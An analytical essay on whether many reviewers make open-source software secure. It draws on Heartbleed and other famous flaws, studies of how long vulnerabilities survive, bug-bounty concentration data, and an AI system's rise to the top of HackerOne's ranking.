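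Defenders missed the flaw for a long time, but attackers may have missed it too. Durumeric and colleagues searched recorded traffic from four sites and found no attempt to exploit it before 7 April. Attacks began within 24 hours of the disclosure and came from almost 700 sources. This suggests that defenders found the flaw first, but traffic from four sites cannot rule out a careful attack elsewhere. Bloomberg News, citing two unnamed sources, reported that the US National Security Agency had known about Heartbleed for most of its existence and kept it secret, which the agency denied.

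### Two discoveries in twelve days

Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found Heartbleed on 21 March 2014 while reading OpenSSL's source code. Google told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. On 2 April, engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, independently found the flaw while improving a product that tests how software responds to malformed messages.

Mehta found the flaw 737 days after it first appeared in released software, and the second discovery came only 12 days later. If such discoveries came at a steady rate of one every 737 days, the chance of another within 12 days would be less than 2%, which suggests the rate had gone up.

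Apple had repaired a serious error in its own encryption code in February, and in March the developers of GnuTLS, an open-source alternative to OpenSSL, repaired one that had gone unnoticed for about ten years. The publicity gave specialists a good reason to look at OpenSSL. If that is why the two discoveries of Heartbleed came so close together, the flaw was not especially hard for a specialist to find, and very few specialists had been looking until then.

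A leak is another possible explanation. Durumeric and colleagues note that news of the bug spread privately among insiders, and Cloudflare knew about it by 31 March. But they describe Codenomicon's discovery as independent, and Codenomicon's method was quite different from Mehta's. The timing may also have been a coincidence.

### Raymond's reply

Many people concluded that Heartbleed had refuted Linus's law. *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014), a blog post at Columbia University, rejected the idea that open-source software is inherently more secure. Raymond replied that in this case "there weren't any eyeballs", according to Business Standard. Scientific American's *Heartbleed Shows Government Must Lead on Internet Security* (2014) also blamed a shortage of eyeballs.

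Marquess's essay in Zeus News gives reasons to doubt this. The whole OpenSSL community could see the code, as could large companies and governments that depended on it. Academic researchers had also studied OpenSSL closely enough to publish papers and report other flaws, and any of them would have been proud to find this one. If all these people had read the heartbeat code and missed the error, that would be strong evidence against Linus's law.

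A researcher can study OpenSSL for years without reading the heartbeat code, which was a small, new and little-used part of a very large program. OpenBSD developers wrote on a slide that people had looked at OpenSSL's code, found it horrible, and gone back to their own work, hoping its maintainers knew what they were doing. These developers were not neutral, since they had started a rival version of OpenSSL. Still, their account would explain how so many people could have seen the code when so few had checked it.

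Nobody knows how many people read the faulty lines between 2012 and 2014, because readers who didn't notice the error had no reason to report reading them. Seggelmann and Henson missed the error and Mehta found it, but that is too little information to estimate how likely a reader was to spot it.

Raymond also wrote a longer answer on his blog. According to DesdeLinux's *With many glances, all mistakes will be obvious*, he argued that critics focus on the bug they can see and forget that closed software may contain worse ones that nobody outside the company can look for. That is possible, but Heartbleed is not evidence for it. Raymond added that "many eyes" refers more to the variety of reviewers' assumptions than to the number of reviewers, so a few people who think differently can do better than a large group with the same blind spot.

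This is a sensible view of reviewing, and it agrees with the arithmetic of shared blind spots. But it brings Raymond much closer to his opponents, because believers in elite researchers can also accept the law if it requires only a handful of unusual people. In an e-mail that Portside quotes, Raymond called for a dedicated "brigade" to hunt for flaws like Heartbleed before they cause serious problems. That would be a standing team of specialists, which is very different from his bazaar model.

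### Whether the law can fail

Datamation's *Does Heartbleed Disprove Open Source Is Safer* (2014) points out that Linus's law applies only when there are enough eyeballs, so it seems impossible to disprove. A flaw found quickly can be explained by enough eyeballs, and one that lasts for years by too few. If "enough" means however many it took, the law is true by definition and we learn nothing about software from it.

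The law can be tested if its defenders say in advance how many reviewers are enough. For example, they might say that 50 competent reviewers are enough to catch a mistake like the missing length check. If each reviewer independently had a 10% chance of noticing it, all 50 would miss it only about once in 200 cases. A project that recorded 50 careful readings of a function and later found such a mistake in it would therefore have good evidence against the claim. Heartbleed cannot test the claim because OpenSSL kept no record of who read its code.

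The software engineer Robert Glass called Linus's law a fallacy in 2003, partly because studies of code review had found that only the first two to four reviewers are very useful and that later ones find far fewer bugs. But the law predicts the same pattern if most bugs are easy to find. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each bug, two reviewers find 75% of the bugs and four find 94%, so a fifth has few left to find. Glass's point counts against large crowds only if the remaining bugs are important and more reviewers would not find them.

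In 2020 Idan Amit and Dror Feitelson compared popular open-source projects with less popular ones from the same organisations. Among Google's projects, the popular ones had a 27% higher rate of bug fixes. This fits Linus's law, and equal rates would have counted against it. But the study covered bugs in general, and the Chromium data had shown only a weak association between ordinary bugs and vulnerabilities.

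Raymond's reply is therefore plausible for Heartbleed, but it makes the law much less useful as a reason to trust open-source software. A company considering a program usually cannot tell whether enough qualified people have read its public code.

### Buying attention

In Coding Horror, Jeff Atwood proposed addressing the shortage of reviewers by paying people to find bugs, through bounties and contests with large prizes. He accepted that public code is likely to get more review than code that only ten employees can see. But he argued that checking somebody else's code is harder than writing your own, that programmers produce far more code than anyone can check, and that only a tiny fraction of them have the right background in security. If OpenSSL could not attract enough reviewers naturally, he saw little hope for other projects.

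The discovery of Heartbleed supports part of this argument. Google employed Mehta, and Codenomicon was a commercial company, so neither find came from a volunteer. But a bounty does not seem to have been the motive. An industry fund paid Mehta $15,000 afterwards, and he gave it away. His salary mattered more, because it let him spend time on code with no obvious flaws.

Scientific American explains why so few companies had paid to audit OpenSSL. Its security is a public good, because once it exists, nobody can stop others from benefiting. Each company that used OpenSSL could therefore hope that another would pay for an audit. The article suggests that an audit costing a million or two dollars might well have prevented Heartbleed.

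Marquess's account shows that money alone was not enough. In April 2014 the foundation had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody was working on, because no qualified OpenSSL developer had time. Some customers asked whether more money would help, and he had to turn them down. Money also buys attention only for what the customer wants, and OpenSSL's customers had for years paid mainly for features and certificates.

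Business Standard reports that the public donated $17,000 after the disclosure. That would have bought 68 hours of work at the team's own rate. Industry gave larger sums. The Linux Foundation, a trade organisation, started a fund that promised to support two full-time OpenSSL developers. In July 2014, Google announced Project Zero, a full-time team that looks for zero-days in any widely used software.

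Openness still helped, because Google could have an employee read OpenSSL's code without anyone's permission. It could not have done that with a competitor's closed product. Publishing the code lets any user with enough money pay for a review, though it does not ensure that anyone will.

Atwood worried that his own solution would lead people to hold back a flaw until they could get a higher price for it, and researchers to ignore projects without a budget, such as OpenSSL.

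### Shellshock, PwnKit, Log4Shell and xz

Other famous flaws in open-source software lasted much longer than Heartbleed, and one lasted only a few weeks.

| Flaw | In the code from | Public in | Time hidden | First public finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | December 2011 | April 2014 | 2 years 3 months | Neel Mehta at Google, then Codenomicon |
| Shellshock | 1989 | September 2014 | 25 years | Stéphane Chazelas, a Unix specialist |
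| PwnKit | 2009 | January 2022 | More than 12 years | The security company Qualys |
| Log4Shell | 2013 | December 2021 | 8 years | Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team |
| xz backdoor | February 2024 | March 2024 | 5 weeks | Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft |

Shellshock was a flaw in Bash, a program that runs typed commands on Linux and similar systems. Bash accepted small pieces of program code through its settings, and it also ran any commands added after that code. Some web servers copied text from visitors into those settings, so a visitor could run commands on the server. There were no web servers when the flaw was introduced in 1989, so people overlooked this danger for less than the 25 years that the flaw went undiscovered.

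Within about a week of the disclosure, several researchers had found five more flaws in the same part of Bash, including one that the first patch had left open. They knew where to look and what kind of mistake to expect, so their quick success after 25 years without a public report is weaker evidence for Linus's law than it looks. In the code review experiment on poor input checking, a warning was enough to let many developers see a vulnerability they had missed. The first discovery, which Chazelas made without such help, therefore attracted more searchers and also made each of them more effective.

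PwnKit was a flaw in a standard Linux tool that lets authorised users run programs with higher privileges. If somebody started the tool with an empty list of arguments, it handled its memory wrongly, and any user of the machine could take full control. The programmer Ryan Mallon described the bug on a blog in 2013 but did not find a way to exploit it, and Qualys found one eight years later. An ordinary programmer had found the bug, but it took specialists to recognise it as a serious vulnerability.

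Qualys has found several flaws of this kind. In 2021 it disclosed one in sudo, another tool for running programs with higher privileges, that was almost ten years old. In 2024 it reported a flaw in OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to distant machines, and estimated that more than 14 million servers might be vulnerable. OpenSSH's developers had fixed that flaw in 2006 but accidentally reintroduced it in a version released in March 2021. Nobody reported its return for more than three years, so having many people look at a project does not ensure that they will notice when an old flaw comes back.

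Log4Shell came from a deliberate feature. Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record events, would fetch and run code from another computer if the text it was recording contained a certain instruction. An attacker could put the instruction in a user name or a chat message. Security researchers had explained the general technique at a conference in 2016, but no one reported that it worked on Log4j until 2021. Three more vulnerabilities in Log4j followed before the end of that December, and as with Shellshock, their finders had the benefit of the first discovery.

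Unlike the other flaws, the xz backdoor was deliberate. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of the maintainer of xz, a compression tool, and then hid malicious code in two releases. The code could give its author access to other people's servers through OpenSSH. Freund noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to xz, and published a warning before the affected versions had reached most Linux users.

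Freund's discovery closely matches the process Raymond described. Freund was not a security researcher and was not looking for a vulnerability, but he noticed a symptom, was in the habit of measuring small delays, and knew enough to trace the cause. The discovery is also a clear exception to Schneier's view that ordinary use does not reveal security flaws, although it depended on the attacker's code being slow enough to notice. The attack also exploited the openness of the bazaar, since Jia Tan had joined the project as a helpful volunteer.

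All the finders in the table were highly skilled, which supports the view that ordinary searchers contribute little to the most serious finds. But they worked for different organisations, had different specialities, and used methods ranging from auditing code to measuring a database's speed. An organisation that had hired only one of them could not have counted on finding the other four flaws. These cases therefore support Raymond's argument about variety better than his slogan about numbers.

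### How long vulnerabilities usually last

Famous cases do not show how long a typical vulnerability survives. In 2006, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied this using seven and a half years of OpenBSD records. They found that 62% of the vulnerabilities reported in that period were already in the code when the period began. Those flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

There was also strong statistical evidence that reports of these old flaws in OpenBSD were becoming less frequent. This helps in choosing between Anderson's models, because in the program with a million obscure bugs, finding a few thousand barely changes how many remain. The decline suggests that OpenBSD's developers were slowly reducing the number of flaws left to find. It could also mean that people were putting less effort into finding old flaws, which the number of reports does not measure.

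In 2022 Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues published a much larger study of open-source projects. Determining exactly when a particular vulnerability entered the code is often hard, so they estimated averages over large groups. The average vulnerability stayed in the code for about four years. The average was about two years in Chromium and about seven in OpenSSL.

The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, as they would if a flaw's chance of discovery stayed the same each year. An average lifetime of four years implies a chance of about 22% a year, almost the same as the 23% implied by the OpenBSD median. For OpenSSL, the chance is about 13%.

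Heartbleed lasted two years and three months, which is not especially long for an OpenSSL vulnerability. If these vulnerabilities last seven years on average, more than 70% would survive longer than that. Heartbleed became famous because it was easy to exploit and affected so many sites.

The exponential pattern is also somewhat surprising. If half of a program's flaws have a 50% chance of discovery each year and the other half have a 5% chance, 3% of the easy flaws and 77% of the hard ones remain after five years. About 96% of the remaining flaws are then hard, so discoveries should become much rarer as flaws age. A steady rate suggests that flaws differ less in difficulty than in this example, or that searchers and their tools improved enough over the years to compensate.

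Raymond and Atwood would both expect the difference between Chromium and OpenSSL, since Google pays many people to work on Chromium, while OpenSSL had one full-time developer. But Chromium is also a younger project, which limits how old its flaws can be. Its developers also rewrite code often, which removes some flaws before they get old.

Lifetimes are also a doubtful measure of progress because finding old flaws raises the average. If a project fixes ten one-year-old flaws in a year, the average lifetime is one year. If a better searcher also finds five 16-year-old flaws, the average rises to six years, although the software has become safer. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of vulnerabilities when they were fixed was increasing, which they linked to the code getting older. The old flaws that AI models have recently found will raise such averages further.

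*SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) examined what happened after discovery to 6,946 Linux kernel bugs that Google's automatic testing system had reported and that were later repaired. In about one case in ten, the repair was in a different directory from the code that had crashed. The median time from report to repair was 55 days for these bugs, against 33 days for the rest. This gives some support to Raymond's idea that the length of the trail from symptom to cause matters. Even 55 days is short, though, compared with the years that vulnerabilities in the other studies stayed in the code.

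The same study shows that people can easily underestimate a bug they have already seen. About a quarter of the reports described a problem that looked harmless, such as a warning or an unresponsive program. In 10.8% of those cases, the fix changed code that protects memory, where serious vulnerabilities often occur. Mallon's experience with PwnKit was therefore probably not unique.

### The flaws that nobody counts

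A list of old vulnerabilities includes only flaws that the crowd missed, so it does not show what share of flaws the crowd catches. Suppose that volunteers catch 95 of a program's 100 flaws within a month and miss the other five for ten years. Those five may become famous, and each will look like a failure of Linus's law, even though the volunteers caught 95% of the flaws in the first month. If they had caught only five and missed 95, journalists would have more stories to write, but each story would be much the same.

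Flaws caught before release leave few traces. When a reviewer points out a missing length check at that stage, the author fixes it, and there is usually no CVE because no user ever had the flawed version. If Henson had noticed Seggelmann's mistake on New Year's Eve, hardly anyone would have heard of it.

The published record also omits flaws that nobody has found yet and flaws that attackers found and kept secret. Including them would make the crowd look worse, so it is unclear whether the record overstates or understates the crowd's performance overall.

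Elite researchers benefit from a similar bias. Qualys publishes an advisory when an audit succeeds, but a team that spends three months on a program and finds nothing rarely announces it. The famous discoveries show that specialists can find flaws that everyone else has missed for a decade, but not how many hours of expert work such a discovery takes, or whether spending the same money on a larger group of ordinary reviewers would have found more.

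Researchers can avoid most of these problems by planting flaws and counting how many the reviewers catch. This is difficult in a working project because the reviewers must not know about the test and the flaws must not reach users. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota secretly sent flawed patches to Linux developers to see whether they would notice. The developers were furious when they found out, and in 2021 a leading maintainer banned contributions from the whole university.

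## How much of bug bounty finding is done by a few people

Bug bounty programmes keep a record of everyone they pay, and researchers have used these records to measure what share of the bugs a few people find. It is harder to tell from the records how many bugs would go unfound without those people, because of how bounties work.

### How a bounty works

A company first publishes the programme's scope, which lists the websites, apps or devices that outsiders may test and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. A hunter who finds a flaw within the scope sends a report explaining how to reproduce it. Staff then check whether the flaw is real and new, and if so, the company pays according to how serious it is. Before July 2024, Google paid up to $31,337 for a flaw that let a stranger run commands on its servers, but $100 for one that let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser on a low-priority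 site. Google runs its own programmes, while many smaller companies use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd.

Hata, Guo and Babar explain in *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (2017) that generally only the first valid report of a flaw earns money. If ten hunters find the same flaw, nine earn nothing for it. Sridhar and Ng point out in *Hacking for good* (2021) that duplicate reports are more likely when a company is slow to fix its flaws, since hunters can keep finding a flaw until it is fixed.

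Anyone can join a public programme, but a private one is open only to hunters invited by the company or platform. According to Sridhar and Ng, 79% of HackerOne's programmes were private when the platform last published the figure. Public programmes attracted 3.5 times as many hunters on average, but received roughly ten times as many invalid reports. At Google, Facebook and GitHub, only 4–5% of reports to public programmes qualified for payment, so staff had to read 20 or more reports for each one they paid for. AI-written reports have since added to this work.

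Payment records are difficult to interpret because programmes pay only the first hunter to report a flaw. Suppose that 20 hunters can all find the same ten flaws, but one is always a day faster. That hunter earns all ten bounties, although the company would have received the same reports a day later without that hunter. A hunter's share of the bounties is therefore the most that a programme could have lost without that hunter, and the real loss may be much smaller.

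### The share of reports

The best-known figures come from *Fixing a Hole*, a book chapter by Ryan Ellis, Keman Huang and colleagues. They studied 61 HackerOne programmes over 23 months and one Facebook programme over 45 months. *On Bounties and Boffins*, a 2019 blog post by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, discussed the results and concluded that "only an elite few are getting the work done and cashing in".

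The post's own figures do not support this, because people with fewer than ten bugs earned most of the bounties. They made up 93% of participants and earned 2,523 bounties (about 61%), while the 7% with ten or more bugs earned 1,622 (about 39%). On average, a member of the prolific group earned eight or nine times as many bounties as somebody outside it.

The top 1% of contributors consisted of six people on HackerOne, who earned 161 bounties, and seven on Facebook, who earned 274. Together, the 13 earned about 10% of all the bounties. The true concentration may be somewhat higher, because the researchers could not match usernames between HackerOne and Facebook and would have counted anyone active on both as two people.

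How concentrated bug finding looks also depends on who counts as part of the crowd. HackerOne advertised that more than 300,000 people had signed up, but Trail of Bits notes that many of them never found a bug. Counting all of them would make bug finding look far more concentrated, because the people who had found anything would be a small minority.

Several other studies have measured concentration, though in different units.

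| Data | Period | Unit | Most productive group | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne and Facebook (*Fixing a Hole*) | 23 and 45 months | Paid bounties | 7% of hunters | 39% |
| Wooyun, a Chinese platform | 3.5 years | Reports | 6% of hunters | About 50% |
| 82 bounty programmes | Up to August 2015 | Bounties | 20% of hunters | 64% |
| Mozilla (Firefox and related programs) | Up to January 2021 | CVEs | 22% of reporters | 78% |
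| Linux kernel | Up to January 2021 | CVEs | 28% of reporters | 72% |
| PHP | Up to January 2021 | CVEs | 30% of reporters | 70% |
| Apache web server | Up to January 2021 | CVEs | 41% of reporters | 59% |

The last four rows come from *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* (Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues, 2021), which collected the names of the people who reported 4,756 CVEs in open-source software. For each project, the paper finds the value of p at which the most productive share p of reporters made a share 1 − p of the reports. For Mozilla, p is 22%, because the top 22% of reporters made 78% of the reports. A smaller p means more concentration, and p would be 50% if everybody reported equally often. This p is unrelated to the detection probability, which the earlier arithmetic also called p.

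The same measure allows a rough comparison with the 82 bounty programmes that Hata and colleagues studied. The top 20% of their 2,504 hunters earned 64% of the bounties, which is less than 80%, so p must be above 20%. It cannot be above 36%, because the top 36% must have earned at least 64%. Three of the four open-source projects fall in the same range, although most of their reports earned no bounty. Paying for reports therefore doesn't seem to explain why finding is so uneven.

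Of the 2,193 reporters in the open-source data, 133 were organisations or teams, and a company that runs automated tools on thousands of computers counts the same as a single student. Projects also depend on new people. In a typical year, roughly half of those who reported flaws in Linux or Mozilla were doing so for the first time.

### The share of money and of serious flaws

A count of reports gives a $100 flaw the same weight as a $30,000 flaw. Earnings seem to be more concentrated than reports, at least at the top. Bugcrowd reported in 2016 that its ten highest-paid hunters had received nearly a quarter of all the money it had paid out, although tens of thousands of people had registered.

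Even so, the top hunters in *Fixing a Hole* did not earn much. The seven on Facebook averaged $34,255 a year, which Trail of Bits compares with the pay of a pest control worker in Mississippi. The six on HackerOne averaged $16,544. Trail of Bits suggests that most of them were security professionals with another job, which would mean even the most productive hunters worked on bounties only part-time.

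Trail of Bits also reports that the prolific hunters found the most critical bugs. If so, the elite matters more than its 39% of bounties suggests. But records from Wooyun, a platform that covered Chinese websites, are evidence for the crowd's importance. *An exploratory study of white hat behaviors in a web vulnerability disclosure program* (Zhao, Grossklags and Chen, 2014) examined 16,446 reports there from 3,254 hunters. According to *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures* (Peters, 2015), the study compared 191 very productive hunters, who averaged 43 reports each, with the other 3,063, who averaged about three. Each group made about half of the reports.

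The productive group found slightly more serious flaws on average. Most of its members specialised in SQL injection and cross-site scripting, two very common website weaknesses. The other group found more unusual flaws, such as mistakes in a program's logic or ways around its access controls. This fits Raymond's argument about variety, since a company that relied only on the 191 would have received fewer reports of flaws outside their specialities.

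A year later, Zhao, Grossklags and Liu (2015), in *An Empirical Study of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems*, studied a much larger set of Wooyun data, covering 64,134 flaws and 7,744 hunters. They found that occasional contributors, as a group, did almost as well as the top hunters at finding high-severity flaws.

Wooyun was unusual, however, because hunters could report a flaw in any website without its owner's consent, and Wooyun published the details after 45 days. The reports covered 17,328 organisations, including thousands of government offices and schools, compared with 99 on HackerOne. Many of these sites had probably had little testing before, so serious flaws in them may have been easy to find. The result is weaker evidence about heavily tested software such as Chrome or Windows, where elite skill is likely to matter more.

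### Why a hunter moves on

Maillart and colleagues studied 35 HackerOne programmes and concluded, from curves fitted to the payment records, that a hunter finds only a limited number of bugs in each. The frequency of a hunter's k-th find in a programme fell roughly as k^(−1.85), while the hunter's total reward rose roughly as k^1.40. A tenth find was therefore about 70 times rarer than a first, but a hunter who got that far had earned about 25 times as much. The expected payoff is the product of the two and falls as k^(−0.45), so at the tenth find it is about a third of what it was at the first.

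They compared the hunter's choice with the St Petersburg paradox, an 18th-century puzzle about a coin game. The pot starts at $2 and doubles each time the coin lands heads. The first tails ends the game, and the player takes the pot. The player has a 1/2 chance of winning $2, a 1/4 chance of winning $4, and so on, and each possibility adds $1 to the average winnings. There is no limit to the number of tosses, so the average is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play.

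Within one programme, a hunter's chances of earning a reward shrink faster than the rewards grow. Each search also takes time, which the fitted curves leave out. Across all the programmes together, the frequency fell only as k^(−1.05) and the total reward rose as k^1.24, so the expected payoff rose slowly, as k^0.19. Hunters therefore do better by moving to a new programme than by continuing with an old one. Maillart and colleagues advised companies to put more effort into recruiting new hunters than into keeping successful ones.

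The curve for a single programme is weaker evidence for this advice than it appears. It implies that about 28% of hunters with one find make a second, while 84% of those with ten make an eleventh, so hunters with more finds are more likely to make another. Most hunters do stop early, but they may have been casual or unskilled from the start, and the persistent ones do not seem to run out of flaws quickly. The article mentions an upper limit of about 40 bounties per hunter and programme, but one of its captions gives the limit as 400, which would have little effect.

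In another of the fitted curves, the number of bugs found in a programme grew as h^1.10, where h is the number of hunters, so a programme with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many finds. Although this seems to support Linus's law, it doesn't show how much any particular programme would gain by recruiting, because the programmes with more hunters probably had more software to test or paid better. Independent searchers working on a fixed set of flaws cannot produce such a result. Under the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, doubling the crowd always less than doubles the finds, because the new searchers rediscover some of the same flaws.

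Discoveries also slow down after a programme opens. Maillart and colleagues found that the rate fell roughly as t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch, so the tenth week produced about 40% as many finds as the first and the hundredth about 16%. Some programmes were exceptions, including Twitter's, which received reports at an almost constant rate. In a conference transcript from the FTC (2016), the American consumer protection agency, the Wooyun researcher Jens Grossklags said the early peak may include flaws that hunters had stockpiled before the programme opened.

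Zhao and colleagues tested for trends in reports to 49 HackerOne programmes and found a decline in 32 and an increase in eight. They took the decline as a sign that security was improving, but hunters could also have left for newer programmes without finding the remaining flaws. Maillart and colleagues found that each new programme launched in a month was associated with one or two fewer reports to each existing programme. Sridhar and Ng, who also had HackerOne's private data, found no significant effect. They suggested that Maillart and colleagues might have reversed cause and effect, because a platform that produces many reports attracts new customers.

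### What more money buys

If companies can get more bugs found by paying more, they have little need to care whether a crowd or an elite finds them. In one of several studies of how hunters respond to pay, Zhao and colleagues found that an extra $100 in a HackerOne programme's average bounty was associated with about three more reports a month. But a fifth of all reports went to programmes that paid nothing, which means many hunters had other motives, such as reputation or practice.

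Using data on more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020, Sridhar and Ng estimated that a 10% increase in pay brought only 1–2% more valid reports. They could not control for the severity of the flaws and thought the true response was probably larger. Older programmes also received fewer reports. A programme at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th, a large difference given that the typical programme received four. Adding new software to the scope may offset some of this decline. Their fullest model explained only about 40% of the variation in reports.

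Such averages can hide differences between hunters. HackerOne's managers told Sridhar and Ng that beginners care least about pay because they want experience, while the best hunters have better offers elsewhere. Google later provided a test when it raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024, the first substantial change in more than ten years. It left the rewards for its least sensitive systems unchanged.

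*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before Google raised its bounties with the six months after, using data on 957 vulnerabilities from 487 hunters. Google received about 37 vulnerabilities a month before the change and about 50 after. This was a small response relative to the rise in pay, close to what Sridhar and Ng had found on HackerOne.

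Reports about the most sensitive systems increased much more, from one every three months to more than three a month. There were about six in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after. Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 5.7 a month. These numbers are small, so the estimates based on them are very uncertain, but increases this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

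Wang and colleagues separated the hunters who had reported to Google before the increase from those who had not. The veterans accounted for little of the rise in total finds, but they found more of the flaws in the most sensitive systems. Apparently they could have found such flaws earlier but had not thought it worth the effort. The number of newcomers per month hardly changed, and most still found nothing, but several of those who joined after the increase were unusually productive in their first six months.

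The additional serious flaws reported to Google therefore came from a few very good hunters, some of whom had never reported to it before. This supports the view that skilled people find most of the hardest flaws. It also gives Google a reason to keep the programme open to everyone, since it could not have invited people whose ability it did not know of.

One weakness of the comparison is that Google launched a separate programme for its cloud services in October 2024, and the publicity may have attracted hunters. When the researchers removed all cloud flaws, total finds no longer rose, but serious ones still did. They also excluded finds from grants and special events for top hunters, which probably makes the elite's contribution look smaller than it was.

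### What the concentration shows

Some concentration would occur even if every hunter were equally good. Suppose hunters find bugs at random, averaging one each in a given period. Many would find nothing and never appear in the records. Of those who found something, 58% would have found exactly one bug, and the luckiest 20% would have found about 36% of the bugs. Hata and colleagues found that about 60% of hunters had a single bounty, which is almost the same share, but that the top 20% had 64% of the bounties. Luck can therefore explain part of the concentration, but not most of it.

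Differences in working time may explain as much of the rest as differences in skill. A hunter who works 40 hours a week will find about ten times as many flaws as an equally skilled one who works four. The vast majority of hunters work part time, according to Sridhar and Ng, and 27% are full-time students. The records don't include hours worked, so we can't tell from them how much of a hunter's success comes from skill and how much from time.

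A hunter's choice of targets also affects how many flaws they find. Hata and colleagues questioned seven active hunters, which is too few for firm conclusions. The four who worked on many programmes spent from under two hours to six hours on each find. The three who concentrated on particular products, mainly Chromium and Firefox, generally needed days, though one of them said most of that time was computer time. A ranking by number of finds would favour the hunters with many quick targets, even if the others found flaws that almost nobody else could.

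Automated tools can also concentrate bounty findings among a few people. Ruohonen and Allodi (2018), in *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, found a large gap in productivity between hunters on Open Bug Bounty, and thought it was probably related to differences in knowledge and to automated tools. Trail of Bits describes how a hunter might become very good at finding a few classes of bug, set up a scanner for them, and run it whenever a new programme opens. Such a hunter could earn many bounties for flaws that other people would soon have found.

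Private invitations can make an early lead grow. If platforms invite the hunters with the best records, those hunters get access to software that fewer people have searched, so they find more and receive more invitations. Two people with the same ability could end up with very different totals because one was lucky in the first month. In *Diversity or Concentration?*, Huang, Siegel and colleagues studied 567 HackerOne hunters who had worked on more than one programme. Those with middling reputations concentrated on a few programmes, while those at the top spread their work more widely, which could be due to broader skill or to more invitations.

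Platforms have much of the data needed to distinguish these explanations. Duplicate reports show which flaws more than one person found, and how far apart in time they found them. If most of the top hunters' finds have duplicates within a few weeks, speed is the main reason for their success. Invitation records would show whether hunters became more productive before or after they got into private programmes. Sending some invitations at random would give better evidence, because the hunters who received them would not differ in ability, on average, from those who didn't.

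Hours are harder to measure, since hunters rarely record the time they spend finding nothing. The most direct solution would be to pay a mixed group of hunters to search the same software for the same number of hours, without telling them what the others had found. That would provide the detection probabilities that bounty records lack.

The open-source records suggest that the top reporters are not interchangeable. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that only 83 of more than 2,000 reporters had reported flaws in two or more of the four projects. Of the 18 people or organisations with more than 20 reports about Linux, 13 had an unusual mix of finds, with more than half in one broad category. Ten of these 13 mostly reported flaws in security measures such as permissions and cryptography, and the other three mostly reported memory errors.

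### Hiring the best or inviting everyone

Trail of Bits argued that if a few hunters do most of the valuable work, a company should hire them as consultants. The company would avoid thousands of worthless reports and could decide what the consultants examined and on what terms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security* drew much the same conclusion from *Fixing a Hole*. Trail of Bits sells security audits, so it has an interest in this advice, but its point about control is good. Hunters choose their own targets and may all skip the dull parts of a program, while a company can tell a consultant to read them, as it could with OpenSSL's heartbeat code.

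*Fixing a Hole* also proposed favouring the elite, but within bounty programmes. It recommended private programmes, prices that rise with each valid report from the same person, and grants that pay good hunters even if they find nothing. Grants pay for useful work that ordinary bounties don't, since a hunter who spends a month on very difficult code and finds no flaw has still produced useful information about it.

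Maillart and colleagues saw drawbacks in Uber's programme, which was designed partly to select hunters for permanent jobs. Hiring a few good hunters would be cheaper than dealing with a crowd if they could all find the same flaws, but if hunters find different flaws, each new one adds findings that the employees cannot. They also warned that hunters who don't expect a job offer might lose interest in the programme.

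The crowd can be cheap as well. An analysis that Sridhar and Ng cite put the average cost of a bounty programme at $85,000 a year, less than the cost of two software engineers in Britain, for an average of 156 different vulnerabilities, or about $545 each. But the figure excludes platform fees and the cost of triage, which could easily be the larger part for a public programme with many invalid reports. It also doesn't show how many of the 156 were serious.

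*Fixing a Hole* suggests that the programmes would have lost at most 39% of their paid finds without the prolific 7% of hunters, and at most 61% without everyone else. Both losses would have been smaller than that, because the remaining hunters would have found some of the missing flaws. For a company that wants as many valid reports as possible, this favours a wide crowd. A company worried about a few extremely serious flaws has more reason to pay specialists, as the Google results suggest. Neither set of records shows whether the hunters found the flaws that attackers would have used.

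Many companies can hire experts for the parts of a system where a flaw would do the most damage and leave the rest to a bounty programme, which may also help them decide whom to hire next. Google has done something similar by paying established hunters a retainer and offering bonuses for what they find.

### An AI system at the top of the ranking

In June 2025 the company XBOW announced that its AI system for finding flaws in websites and apps had reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking of bug hunters. The ranking does not measure who the best hacker is, though many people took the result to mean that an AI had become the best in the country.

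HackerOne ranks hunters by the reputation points they earn in a given period. Hunters gain points for valid reports, can lose them for invalid ones, and get a bonus for bounties that are large for the programme. Someone who reports a hundred ordinary flaws can therefore finish far ahead of someone who spends the same months on one extremely difficult flaw. The ranking also isn't adjusted for the hours or money spent finding a flaw, and an AI system can search many websites at once.

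By XBOW's own count, the system had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. At the time of the announcement, companies had fixed about 130 of the flaws and accepted about 300 more, mostly in programmes that thank hunters but do not pay them. Many of the rest were still waiting for a decision. About 200 reports, roughly a fifth of the total, were duplicates of ones somebody else had already submitted. Companies classed another 200 or so as information that needed no repair.

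XBOW's system found serious flaws, including dozens that companies rated critical, and its ranking shows that it could produce valid reports faster than any American hunter on HackerOne. XBOW's staff checked the reports before sending them, as HackerOne's rules for automated tools required, so the ranking reflects the work of both the system and a team of experts. A table of hunters counts them as one extraordinarily productive individual. If HackerOne had listed every run of the system as a separate hunter, the same finds would have looked like the work of a large crowd.

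## Whether crowds and attackers find the same flaws

Reporting a flaw stops an attacker from using it only if the attacker already knows about it or would have found it before users installed the patch. A high total of valid reports, like XBOW's, does not show whether attackers knew about any of the flaws.

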